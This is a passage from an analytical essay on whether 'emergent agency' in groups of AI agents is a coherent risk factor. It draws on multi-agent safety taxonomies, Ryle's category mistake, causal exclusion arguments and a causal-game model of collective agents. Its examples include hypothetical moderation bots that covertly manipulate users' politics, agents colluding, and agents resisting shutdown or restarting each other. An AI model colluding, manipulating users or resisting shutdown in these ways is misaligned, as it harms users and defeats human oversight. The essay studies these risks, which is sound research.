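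The taxonomy has no entry for collective agency at any level. Its "emergent systemic risk horizon" comes closer to the idea. This is the boundary beyond which a group's behaviour becomes unstable even though every model in it remains aligned, meaning it does what its designers intended. Beyond the horizon, correcting individual agents or connections no longer restores the system. This resembles the kind of persistence that might justify ascribing a goal to a group, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because systems without goals can persist in the same way. A traffic jam, for example, can survive the removal of any one car.

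Bisconti and colleagues propose three dimensions that predict when a system will reach the horizon. "Interaction topology" is the pattern of who communicates with whom. "Cognitive opacity" is how far the agents' reasoning is hidden or impossible to interpret. "Objective divergence" is how far the agents' goals drift apart. Under this last dimension, they write that small differences in rewards, data or methods of reasoning can push the system towards "emergent objectives", such as maximising agreement among the agents. These would be emergent goals in Hammond and colleagues' sense. Bisconti and colleagues treat them more like a risk factor than a failure, since they include them in a dimension that predicts risk.

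However, this dimension conflates two kinds of drift. It is defined as agents' goals moving away from each other, but the proposed measure, "goal drift", compares the objectives at the start with the behaviour after a long interaction. Suppose ten agents begin by trying to give accurate answers and all end up trying to agree with one another. Their goal drift is high, although their goals have not diverged from each other. A group that collapsed into random behaviour would also have high goal drift without having acquired any goal. The measure might show that a group has left its original objective, but an observer would need another test to tell whether it had a new one.

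Bisconti and colleagues argue that, once collective dynamics emerge, "the boundary between cause and consequence dissolves". They are right that a result can become a cause. If agents converge on an answer, their agreement leads others to adopt it, which strengthens the agreement. But an observer with good records could still work out that agreement in one round influenced agreement in the next. Feedback instead undermines the practice of permanently labelling a whole category, such as "false consensus", as a cause or a consequence.

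Bisconti and colleagues present their taxonomy as conceptual and leave its validation to future experiments. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) uses the same three levels but adds a separate one for single agents. It puts sycophancy and scheming there, which Bisconti and colleagues had listed as micro-level risks of interaction, and moves polarisation from the macro to the meso level. Reid and colleagues list emergent collective agency as a failure mode and cite Bisconti and colleagues when they describe it as a property of the population and not of any participant, although Bisconti and colleagues' own taxonomy has no entry for it.

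*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "emergent" in another sense, to describe how risks combine. Several simpler phenomena may together produce "chaotic negative behaviour", a risk greater than the sum of its parts. That outcome would be very bad, but chaos is a poor sign of agency, because ascribing a goal to a group is useful only if it makes the group easier to predict.

### Harmful behaviour in a survey of safety tests

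*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave and sorts the risks into ten categories, one of which is multi-agent risks. For that category it cites Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors, but instead lists five ways the risks appear: collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, coordination failures and "emergent harmful behavior". The last means behaviour of the whole system that arises from interaction and that no individual agent was designed to produce.

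This wording avoids two of the problems with emergent agency. The word "harmful" excludes the successful team of coding agents, and a tester can identify a "behavior" without finding a collective goal. The wording suits a survey of benchmarks, since a test can score what a system does much more easily than what it wants. But a tester would have nothing to record under this heading if a group had a dangerous capability and had not yet used it.

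Li and colleagues have a separate category for loss of control, which includes agents that acquire resources or resist being shut down. Hammond and colleagues fear that a collective might acquire similar goals, but Li and colleagues describe these as behaviour of individual agents. If a group resisted shutdown only because its members kept restarting each other, it could fit under either loss of control or multi-agent risks. For harm that agents do with their tools, Li and colleagues say they classify by root cause, not surface behaviour. The same rule would put this group under multi-agent risks.

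The table compares the categories that come closest to collective agency.

| Taxonomy | Date | Category used | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | February 2025 | "Emergent agency", a risk factor | Systems that are harmless alone combine and overcome each other's limits |
| Bisconti and colleagues | December 2025 | No entry; emergent objectives come under "objective divergence", a predictor of risk | Small differences in the agents' rewards, data or methods of reasoning |
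| Slattery and colleagues | March 2026 | No entry; the nearest is subdomain 7.6, "multi-agent risks" | Incentives and the structure of the multi-agent system |
| Li and colleagues | May 2026 | "Emergent harmful behavior", a way that multi-agent risks show themselves | Interactions with effects that no agent's design intended |
| Reid and colleagues | August 2026 | "Emergent collective agency", a failure mode | Substrate responsiveness and persistent agent presence; also emergent-norm formation, in the text only |

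The taxonomies agree more about causes than about categories, since in every row the problem arises from how the agents interact. Reid and colleagues are the most specific about which conditions an organisation should look for. Calling collective agency a failure helps here, because it prompts people to ask what caused it. Their account is still mostly theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents shaping or capturing their own infrastructure at scale.

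### Risks listed apart from their sources

Computer scientists separated emergent failures from their causes well before groups of language models became a concern. Jeffrey Mogul's *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006) lists kinds of misbehaviour, such as deadlock and unwanted oscillation, separately from causes, such as decentralised control and unexpected sharing of resources. David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers failures that arise when several systems optimise at once, such as one system co-opting another's goal. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by Philipp Altmann and colleagues, traces emergent effects to a mismatch between what designers want from the whole system and the local goals or information they give each agent. These effects can range from small deviations to catastrophes.

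*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, applies a similar separation to society as a whole. Based on a review of 86 papers, it lists 13 categories of systemic risk and, separately, 50 sources that contribute to them. Loss of control is one of the 13 categories. A collective agent might be an instance of that risk if nobody could switch it off, but otherwise it would be at most a source of it. An assessor using the two lists must therefore decide which role collective agency plays in each case.

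The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also lists risks separately from their sources. It specifies four systemic risks, including loss of control. Its sources of risk include a model's capabilities and its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Among these propensities are colluding with other AI models or systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them, so the three failure modes in Hammond and colleagues' scheme are sources of risk in the Code. This classification makes sense because the Code requires developers to assess individual models, and a model's tendency to collude is a good reason to rate it as more dangerous. But a goal that belonged to a group of models, and to none of its members, would not be a propensity of any model that a developer had to assess.

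## Is the collective the thing being rated, or a reason for its rating?

A reason for rating something as risky normally has to differ from the thing itself. An insurer may charge more for a house because it has old wiring or stands near a forest, but not because it is that house. The objection to Hammond and colleagues' list of risk factors is that emergent agency breaks this rule. Network effects and selection pressures are conditions that affect a group of agents, whereas a collective agent is the group, so listing it beside them gives the group as a reason for its own rating.

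Nobody appears to have published this objection, but it is a natural one. If it is right, an assessor working through the list will reach an entry that can't serve the same purpose as the others.

### Ryle's visitor

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way all these parts work together, and the visitor's mistake is to expect one more item of the same kind.

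An inspector going through a checklist at the social networking site would record which moderation bots read each other's output, what their training rewarded and how they adapt to one another. When she reached "emergent agency" and looked for the collective agent, she would already have examined it, because its members are the bots and the links she recorded make them a group.

Australia's industry department seems to support the charge that the collective is the thing being rated rather than a reason for its rating. On its web page about Reid and colleagues' work, the department writes that "the subject of analysis must be the whole multi-agent system". If the whole system is the subject, it can hardly also be something an analyst discovers about the subject. A group of bots is also not one of the "properties of the system's design or operation" that Reid and colleagues count as risk factors.

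This is a good argument against listing collective agents as risk factors for themselves, but the comparison with the university is imperfect. Once the visitor has seen how the colleges and offices work together, he has nothing left to learn about whether there is a university. But the inspector can record every link between the bots and still not know whether treating the group as pursuing a goal helps to predict what it does. She is more like a visitor who has seen the colleges and asks whether the university is any good, which is a sensible question and might affect whether anyone should study there.

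Ryle had another example that suits emergent agency better. Someone new to cricket learns what each player does and then asks which player is responsible for the team spirit. This is also a category mistake, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do all their jobs, not another job like bowling. But a coach can still rate a team's spirit, and a gambler can include it in a list of reasons to expect the team to win.

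So the charge depends on whether emergent agency is more like the university or team spirit. Hammond and colleagues' wording supports both readings and two others.

### A group, a property, an event or a result

Suppose that each moderation bot has its own feed until March, when the engineers merge the feeds. By June the merged feed leans to one political side, and whenever the engineers repair one cause, the tilt comes back by another route. By September the users' opinions have shifted. "Emergent agency" could then name any of these:

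- the group of bots
- how far the group acts like an agent, which by June is quite far
- the change between March and June that made it act like one
- the manipulation of the users

Hammond and colleagues seem to mean the group itself when they recommend research on "Monitoring and Intervening on Collective Agents". If an assessor is rating the moderation bots, the charge of circularity holds for this use of the term, because citing the bots themselves as a risk factor gives no reason for their rating.

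Elsewhere they use the term to mean a property of a collective. They introduce the topic as "the emergence of higher-level forms of agency from a collective of agents", so the collective already exists and comes to have agency. They also write of "capabilities or goals that no individual agent possesses", which are likewise things a group has. This use involves no category mistake. "These bots are risky because together they act as if they were trying to move public opinion" gives a good reason for a rating, and it could be true of one group and false of another with the same number of bots and the same owner.

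*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "emergent agency" to mean an event when it discusses what might make "the transition to higher-level agency" easier. An event can also be a reason for a rating, as when a regulator reassesses a bank because it has just merged with another. This meaning fits best with the paper's description of risk factors as mechanisms, and with the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, which describes failures that "can arise via" the seven factors.

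Treating emergent agency as the formation of a collective agent also fits the scope that Hammond and colleagues set. They exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, such as the problem of alignment. A group that already has a bad goal poses much the same problem as a single system with a bad goal, but a single system has no equivalent of harmless members combining to produce that goal.

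The drawback is that the danger may last for years after the event, which is soon over. An assessor who arrives in July wants to know what the bots are like now. The date of the change matters mostly because it shows which old tests are out of date.

Finally, Hammond and colleagues illustrate emergent goals with bots that "subtly but systematically manipulate the overall political perspectives of the user population". Ryle's objection doesn't apply here, because the manipulation is a result, not the group itself. But calling the manipulation a risk factor confuses a failure with its cause, which Reid and colleagues forbid. Hammond and colleagues' exception for incompetent or vulnerable agents doesn't cover the bots, because each does its own job competently, and the group, if it has a goal, is good at achieving it.

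An assessor could still use past manipulation as evidence that more will follow, much as an insurer uses a driver's past claims. But to find out what makes the driver dangerous, the insurer would look at traits such as eyesight or a habit of speeding. The corresponding trait of the bots is how far they act together as an agent.

### Rating how agentic a system is

Some researchers already rate agency as a property. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something that a system either has or lacks. They identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

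- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal that its operators or designers give it, without their spelling out how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its designers have built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

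Chan and colleagues compare two ways of reviewing the literature on a subject. With a search engine, the user has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the notes. A more agentic system takes the subject and does the rest. But they write that many factory robots are highly autonomous and still have no agency, because the robots act only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

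Alan Chan and colleagues write that "Agency is the property, agent is the role". On this usage, the charge of category mistake holds only if "agency" in the name of the risk factor means "agent". Chan, the lead author, was also one of the organisers of Hammond and colleagues' report, which makes it more likely that the name refers to a property. This isn't conclusive, because the same report proposes to monitor collective agents and, with more than forty authors, may not use the word consistently.

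Chan and colleagues also treat more agency as a reason to expect more harm. When designers don't specify how a system should reach its goal, it can find solutions that they would have rejected. In their example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles indefinitely, because this earned a high score without finishing the race. They also cite evidence that further reinforcement learning, which plausibly makes language models more agentic, can make them more likely to express aims such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown. They note that this evidence is only suggestive, because expressing an aim is different from pursuing it.

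Chan and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of agency, partly to study "when agency causes or is correlated with observed negative impacts". Researchers can do this only if they can measure agency separately from the harm. Chan and colleagues also suggest that society might agree on a threshold of agency above which it could ban systems from sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice. Such a ban would treat agency as a risk factor in the usual sense, because it would apply to a system before it had hurt anyone, on the ground that its agency made harm more likely.

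*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, already lists agency as a source of risk. Its "Agency" section groups entries under goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion. The catalogue deals with systems built on a single general-purpose model, but if a model's goal-directedness can be a source of risk, it is hard to see why a group's could not.

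*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, instead uses Chan and colleagues' four properties to decide which systems count as agentic. Agency can therefore determine both what an assessor looks at and how she rates it, and there is nothing wrong with this. A port might inspect only ships carrying more than a certain amount of oil, then give the worst rating to those carrying the most. The charge probably gets much of its appeal from this double use, because "collective agent" picks out a group by the same trait that makes it worrying.

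Two years before Hammond and colleagues published their list, Chan and colleagues used "emergent agency" in a different sense. They meant an increase in a single system's agency that nobody deliberately built in and that comes from general improvements in capability. They listed it with economic and military incentives among the factors that will probably make AI systems more agentic. On their account, emergent agency raises the risk of harm by making a system more agentic, which makes it a process that happens to a system rather than the system itself.

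### What a higher score would mean

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who were both advisors on Hammond and colleagues' report, rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change the environment. Goal complexity includes how many steps and sub-goals an agent can handle, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

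They score efficacy by how much an agent can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. An agent that only observes scores 0 in every environment. An agent with a minor impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts physically. Greater impact adds a point or two in each case. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, scores 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a game of Go. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for both.

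The moderation bots show how a group could score higher than its members. A single bot that promotes or hides a few posts has a minor effect, and only through the people who read the feed, so its efficacy is about 2. The group has a substantial and lasting effect because it changes the whole feed for months, so its efficacy is about 3. Goal complexity might also rise, from 1 for a bot that pursues a single goal directly to 2 for a group that needs a longer sequence of actions. These scores are rough, but an assessor could, without making a category mistake, cite the increase as a reason to rate the group as more dangerous than any of the bots.

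Some of these scores make better risk factors than others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that higher efficacy scores represent greater "potential impact and hence associated risk", and they judge an environment partly by how much it matters to human life and well-being. A high efficacy score therefore already includes part of the judgement that the agent could do serious harm, and an assessor who adds it as a separate reason may count the same danger twice. Goal complexity is more independent of harm. A program that draws up a school timetable has to balance many sub-goals, but it is much less dangerous than a landmine, which has at most one very simple goal. Researchers would have to find out whether groups with more complex goals do more harm.

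The two frameworks also disagree about what agency is. Chan and colleagues distinguish it from autonomy, which they think corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of the four parts of agency. An assessor could therefore rate the same group differently depending on the framework.

### Do the scales fit a group?

Both frameworks deal mainly with single systems, and some of their dimensions are hard to apply to groups. Underspecification applies to goals that operators or designers supplied, but nobody supplied an emergent goal. Long-term planning, as Chan and colleagues define it, depends on what designers built a system to do, and nobody designed the moderation bots as a unit. Goal-directedness is much easier to apply to groups because it requires only that a system act *as if* someone had given it an objective. This requirement is close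 to the predictive test that Hammond and colleagues use for goals.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure autonomy against outside control, which usually comes from people but can also come from another AI system. A bot that adjusts its every choice to the other bots in its group may therefore have less autonomy than its owner thinks. The group could still have a lot, because the bots' influence on one another does not come from outside the group. An assessor who scored only the individual bots would miss the group's autonomy.

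Before anyone can score a group, they have to decide which agents belong to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a version of this problem when they ask at what point one agent becomes a different agent, for instance after a model gains new tools. They leave the question open. The problem is harder for groups, whose members may change every day, and here the charge still has some force. The inspector can't use an agency score to decide whether the advertising software on the same site is part of the collective or part of its surroundings.

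The inspector should decide which bots belong to the group, for example by who owns them or which ones share a feed, before she asks how far the group acts like an agent. If she instead includes only the bots whose behaviour fits the goal of moving public opinion, the group will look very goal-directed, but partly because of how she chose it. Anyone could use the same method to find a "collective agent" in a large enough crowd of bots.

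### A diagnosis that is also a risk factor

Doctors diagnose and treat high blood pressure as a condition in its own right, and they also list it as a risk factor for stroke. Emergent agency could likewise be both a fault and a risk factor, despite the complaint that it can't be both. An inspector might report a group's unwanted goal as a fault and also treat it as a reason to expect collusion. A condition can be a risk factor only for something other than itself, as in Reid and colleagues' account, where substrate capture makes collusion possible.

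This reply defends emergent agency as a risk factor only if the term means a property that a group has or a change that it undergoes, rather than the group itself. Doctors count hypertension, a condition that a patient has, as a risk factor for stroke, but they don't count the patient as one.

The comparison also makes emergent agency look better established as a risk factor than it is. Doctors can measure blood pressure years before any stroke, and large trials have found that lowering it prevents strokes. Neither framework provides a comparable instrument for groups, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating measures is still a large task even for single agents. Hypertension is accepted as a risk factor for stroke because of evidence that the analogy can't supply for emergent agency.

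### When the group is one party among several

One can also defend the listing even if "emergent agency" means the group itself, because a collective agent can take part in conflict or collusion with agents outside it. Hammond and colleagues don't restrict agency to individuals, since they name both corporations and humans as other kinds of intelligent agents. One of the collective goals they fear is competition with other groups.

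Suppose that a rival site has its own moderation bots, which push opinion the other way. Each group answers the other with more extreme posts, until people leave both sites. Both groups lose users they could have influenced, so both would have met their own goals better by holding back. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. An assessor rating the two sites together can name one group of bots as a source of risk, because the group is only part of what is being rated. An assessor rating a city can name a chemical plant for the same reason, and ISO's definition of a risk source allows for both.

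This works only if the assessor is rating something larger than the group. If she is rating one site's bots, the group is all she is rating, and the objection still applies.

Even in the larger system, it is doubtful that the group itself raises the rating. All seven risk factors presuppose agents, and nobody lists "agents" as an eighth. A collective agent deserves special attention because nobody deployed or tested it, and perhaps nobody knows it exists. The relevant fact is about the two sites, where an unplanned agent has formed. So this reply amounts to a defense of emergent agency as an event or a property after all.

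It also fails for collusion inside the group. If two pricing bots collude so closely that it is useful to treat them as one agent, the parties to the collusion are still the two bots. The pair itself becomes a party only if it colludes with someone else, such as a third seller.

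## Can collective agency be a cause alongside the interactions that make it up?

If emergent agency is a property of a group, an assessor can cite it as a reason to rate the group dangerous. It is less clear that she can cite it *in addition to* network effects and the other entries in the list. The moderation bots' collective goal, if they have one, comes from what each bot does and how the bots affect one another. If she has already counted those interactions as causes of the tilted feed, the goal may not be a further cause.

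Philosophers have long argued about whether a pain can cause anything that the brain doesn't already cause, and the problem is much the same.

### A verdict and its votes

A cause and its effect are separate things, and the effect normally comes later. Constitution is the relation between a whole and the parts and interactions that make it up. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, imagines a court of three judges that convicts only if all three vote to convict. The first judge's vote to convict causes her to feel nervous, because the defendant may be innocent, but a cup of tea might calm her without changing the vote. The three votes constitute the verdict, so nobody could change the verdict without changing at least one vote.

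The verdict can't change unless a vote does, but a judge can sometimes change her vote without changing the verdict. This is because only one combination of votes amounts to a conviction, while seven amount to an acquittal.

Hammond and colleagues' claim about supervenience, on its more generous reading, implies that a group's bots and their links determine its goal. If so, the goal resembles the verdict. Changing the goal would then require changing a bot or a link, although some changes to the bots would leave the goal the same.

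A researcher therefore cannot test the effect of the collective goal by comparing two groups with identical bots and links but different goals, because no such groups exist. An insurer, by contrast, can test whether old wiring causes fires by comparing houses that have different wiring but are equally close to a forest.

### Does the lower level do all the work?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used this kind of dependence to argue that mental states cause nothing if they are distinct from physical states. Suppose Ann feels a pain and winces. Her pain depends on the state of her brain, and that state is enough to make her wince. If the pain is distinct from the brain state, it does not cause the wince unless the wince has two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment. Kim found it incredible that every effect of every mental state would have two sufficient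 causes in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states the principle behind the argument as a rule that no event can have more than one sufficient cause.

The argument applies easily to the bots. Their individual deletions and promotions are enough to skew the feed, so a collective goal distinct from the bots and their links appears to have no effect of its own.

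But Kim's argument may rule out too many causes. Blanchard notes that several philosophers have extended it to every object that has parts. Firing a gun would then not cause the victim's death, because the gun's particles are enough to cause it. Most of these philosophers treat this as an objection to Kim, who himself tried to show that his argument did not have this consequence. The same objection applies here, because a moderation bot is made up of a very large number of calculations on a chip. If the group causes nothing because the bots' actions are enough, then the bots and the network effects among them cause nothing either, because the calculations are enough. So nobody can consistently use Kim's argument to remove emergent agency from the list of risk factors and keep the rest.

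Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, reaches a similar conclusion from interventionism, a popular theory of causation that James Woodward developed most fully. On this theory, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while other relevant factors stay fixed. The intervention must not affect the second by a separate route. For example, changing the air pressure alters both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but this doesn't show that barometers cause storms.

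Adapted to the moderation bots, Baumgartner's argument has four steps:

1. If the group's goal causes the tilt, it must be possible to change the goal without disturbing any cause of the tilt that works by a separate route.
2. The bots and their links cause the tilt. They make up the goal and do not cause it, so their route to the tilt does not run through the goal.
3. Nobody can change the goal without changing the bots or their links.
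4. No proper intervention on the goal is therefore possible, so the goal does not cause the tilt.

Unlike Kim's argument, this one makes no assumption about how many sufficient causes an event can have. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner therefore describes it as resting on weaker premises than the classical versions. However, he doesn't accept its conclusion. He thinks science should settle whether large-scale properties cause anything, so he infers that one of the premises is false. Either interventionists have defined causation too strictly, or the large-scale property is not distinct from its small-scale basis.

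### What should stay fixed?

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. On his revised theory, an intervention on a whole may also change whatever makes it up. This seems sensible, since a company testing whether better morale increases sales doesn't try to improve morale while keeping every employee's state of mind the same. The bots' collective goal can then cause the feed's tilt, provided that the tilt disappears when somebody alters the bots enough to change the goal.

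Blanchard objects that Woodward's revised definition makes it too easy for a whole to count as a cause. One way to change the court's verdict is to change the first judge's vote, which also makes her less nervous. The definition therefore counts the verdict as a cause of her nervousness, even if she never learns it.

An inspector could run into the same problem. Suppose one moderation bot records every post it hides, and its records fill a disk. Some ways of changing the group's goal would make this bot hide fewer posts, so the collective goal would count as a cause of the full disk, even though the other bots had nothing to do with it. The inspector would then blame the collective for things that one member does alone.

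Another response restricts what can go into a single causal model. Under a rule called "independent fixability", it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while holding the others at any of theirs. The first judge's vote and her nervousness can appear in the same model, but the three votes and the verdict cannot. A model of the moderation bots could similarly include their links or their collective goal, but not both.

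Blanchard argues that this response fails too, because it either excludes wholes as causes or gives them credit for what their parts do, depending on what else a good model has to include. He concludes that the problem is still open. Everyone in this dispute accepts that nobody can change a whole while holding fixed everything that makes it up, and they disagree only about whether a whole can still be a cause.

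### When the details make no difference

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, argue that whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the facts of the case. They define a cause as something that makes a difference, so that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred without it. Ann's exact brain state may not count as the cause of her wince, because if a few neurons had fired differently she would probably still have been in pain and still have winced, whereas her pain does count if she would not have winced without it. The higher-level description is therefore the right one when the effect does not depend on the lower-level details.

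For the bots, this test uses the same evidence as the question of whether they have a collective goal at all. If the engineers cut a link and the tilt returns by another route, that link did not make the difference, and the collective goal becomes a better candidate for the cause.

If an outcome is insensitive to details, that is evidence for some higher-level cause, but not necessarily a goal. The tilt may survive the loss of any link because all the bots judge posts with the same biased model. An engineer could check this by replacing the shared model.

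The test also gives the right answer about the nervous judge. If only the second judge had voted to acquit, the verdict would have changed and the first judge would have been just as nervous, so the verdict does not make the difference. But Blanchard thinks requiring causes to fit their effects this closely rules out too many causes. People sometimes survive a shot at close range, so "the gun fired" may not be specific enough to count as the cause of a death. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* also raises two objections to their account and proposes an alternative that he thinks avoids both.

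List has applied this approach to groups of people as well as minds. In *Causation and causal explanation*, a summary of his research, he describes a similar defence, developed with Kai Spiekermann, of some society-level explanations in social science. So it is reasonable to apply the approach to groups of bots, although no version of it makes the collective goal an *additional* cause. On List and Menzies' view, if the goal makes the difference, the exact pattern of links does not. On Woodward's view, both can be causes, but changing the goal already involves changing the bots or their links, so an assessor cannot add the two effects together.

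### Causes over time and make-up at a time

The exclusion problem concerns a whole and its parts at the same moment. It does not rule out earlier events causing a group to become an agent, or the group causing later events.

Suppose that in March the site's owner starts replacing any bot that lowers engagement. The bots that remain are those that happen to work well together, and by June they behave like a single agent. The owner's choices in March and April helped cause the collective agency in June, while the links between the bots in June are part of what makes it up.

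One way to tell the make-up of the group's agency from its history is to imagine an exact copy of the June group, with every bot, memory and link, assembled this morning. The copy would behave as the original does, although no owner had ever selected its members. Only what the copy shares with the original can be part of the make-up of its agency, and anything the copy lacks, such as selection by owners, belongs to the history.

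Hammond and colleagues do not sort their risk factors this way, but the specific problems they list under each factor make it possible to try.

| Risk factor | How it could cause collective agency over time | Is it part of the make-up now? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection pressures | Owners keep the bots that work well together | No, only the bots that resulted are |
| Network effects | Early links allow the bots to adapt to one another | Yes, the present links are |
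| Information asymmetries | Bots that know little come to rely on those that know more | Yes, who knows what is |
| Commitment and trust | Repeated dealings teach bots which promises to believe | Yes, their present readiness to rely on one another is |
| Destabilising dynamics | A sudden shift tips the group into a new pattern | Yes, if the feedback is still running |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker alters several bots so that they act together | The altered bots are, but an outside attacker is not |

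Only selection pressures fall clearly on one side. Even ongoing competition among the bots affects what the group will be like later, while the group's current behaviour depends on the bots running now. Training on human data, which comes under the same heading, is a past cause, but any bad habits it left behind are part of the present group.

Network effects are harder to place because the entry covers several things. "Homogeneity", where many agents are alike and so make the same mistakes, is a fact about the group at one time. "Network rewiring", a change in who is connected to whom, is a process. A rewiring in April can cause collective agency in June, but the connections it leaves behind help to make up that agency. Whether network effects cause emergent agency or constitute it therefore depends on which links are meant and when they existed, so an assessor has to specify both.

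Destabilising dynamics raise a further difficulty because they include "phase transitions", or abrupt changes in how a whole system behaves. If "emergent agency" means the change by which a group becomes an agent, a phase transition might be that change rather than its cause. Multi-agent security fits least well because it includes swarm attacks, which a group carries out and which could therefore be effects of collective agency.

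A collective agent can also affect its own later make-up. The June group might drive away users who complain, which makes it less likely that anyone will repair the bots in July. Collective agency is then a mediator, a variable through which an earlier cause produces its effect. Here, selection produces the agency, which then produces the harm. This is an ordinary causal claim because each step comes after the last.

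### Games, goals and empty goals

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when a group counts as a single agent. Lewis Hammond also led the Cooperative AI Foundation's report, and the account uses the same predictive standard.

They start from a causal game, which is a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a "mechanism" that determines how it gets its value. If the decision is whether to hide a post, the mechanism is the bot's policy for hiding posts. Mechanisms can depend on one another, as when one bot changes its policy because another has. A solution to the game is a set of mechanisms that are consistent with one another.

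A game can have several solutions. In one of their examples, a couple choose between the opera and a football match. Each would rather go together than alone, but one prefers opera and the other prefers football. Both may choose the opera, both may choose the football, or each may choose at random, with a two-thirds chance of picking their own favourite. All three are solutions because neither person can do better by changing strategy alone.

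A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues define utility as a function of the variables in the diagram rather than as another variable, because they think those variables constitute utility rather than cause it. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, nobody can raise the first agent's utility without lowering the second's. The two utilities are logically connected, so drawing them as separate links in a causal chain would be a mistake.

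A decision-maker is an agent with a certain utility function if its policy is a rational response to that function in every situation. Jørgensen and colleagues usually take "rational" to mean a best response, which is a policy that no other policy would beat in expected utility, given what everyone else is doing.

This definition is too easy to satisfy. If we assume a stone values every outcome equally, lying still is as good a response as any, so the stone counts as a perfectly rational agent. This description predicts nothing, although it isn't false. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it follows different policies in at least two situations.

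Reacting to the world is not enough to make a system a non-trivial agent. A simple thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, a person who wanted to be warm would soon stop turning it on, but the thermostat would keep following the same rule and make the room even colder. The thermostat does not qualify because its policy stays the same, even though its behaviour varies.

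Some empty goals still meet the condition. Suppose a bot changes its policy arbitrarily whenever its neighbour does, and an inspector ascribes to it a utility function that values all outcomes equally. The bot meets the condition because it changes its policy and every policy is a best response under that function. The inspector would also need to check that the goal she ascribes rules out some behaviour.

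### From many agents to one

To decide whether a group is an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two models. The low-level model contains the individual agents. The high-level model has fewer variables and may treat the whole group as one decision-maker. A translation between the models matches low-level variables to each high-level variable, their values to its values, and changes in the low-level mechanisms to changes in the high-level ones.

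The high-level model is a valid abstraction if it correctly predicts both normal behaviour and the effects of interventions. If a researcher changes the low-level model and translates the result into high-level terms, she must get the same result as if she had translated the change first and applied it to the high-level model. This must hold for every change that the translation covers. In a "strong" abstraction, every change to the high-level mechanisms also corresponds to some change at the low level.

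Their main example is an actor-critic system, a two-part learning program that Hammond and colleagues used to illustrate emergent capabilities. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and its utility is that predicted reward. Neither part is trying to maximise the actual reward, yet the system as a whole behaves as if it were.

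An invented example shows why. A light room gives a reward 90% of the time and a dark room 10% of the time. Action A makes the room light 20% of the time, and action B 70% of the time. A good critic predicts an average reward of 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B, so the actor chooses B. If someone swaps the reward rates of light and dark rooms, the critic's predictions change to 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A. An observer who ignored the critic and assumed a single agent that wanted reward would predict both choices correctly.

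Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities in their one-step version of the system. The high-level model contains one decision-maker, the state of the world and the reward. It is a strong abstraction of the low-level model, and its decision-maker responds rationally to the actual reward. This also explains why the system plainly seems to have a reason to manipulate the state of the world, even though a standard method for analysing single agents suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the system might also be modelled as one agent, but gave no argument for this.

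The critic does not appear in the high-level model, so the translation covers changes to the action, the state and the reward but not changes to the critic. If an engineer forced the critic to make bad predictions, the pair might stop pursuing reward, and the high-level model would not predict this. A group can therefore count as one agent under some interventions but not others. Someone who wants to break up a collective agent would presumably care most about the interventions that the high-level model leaves out.

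### Shared goals are not enough

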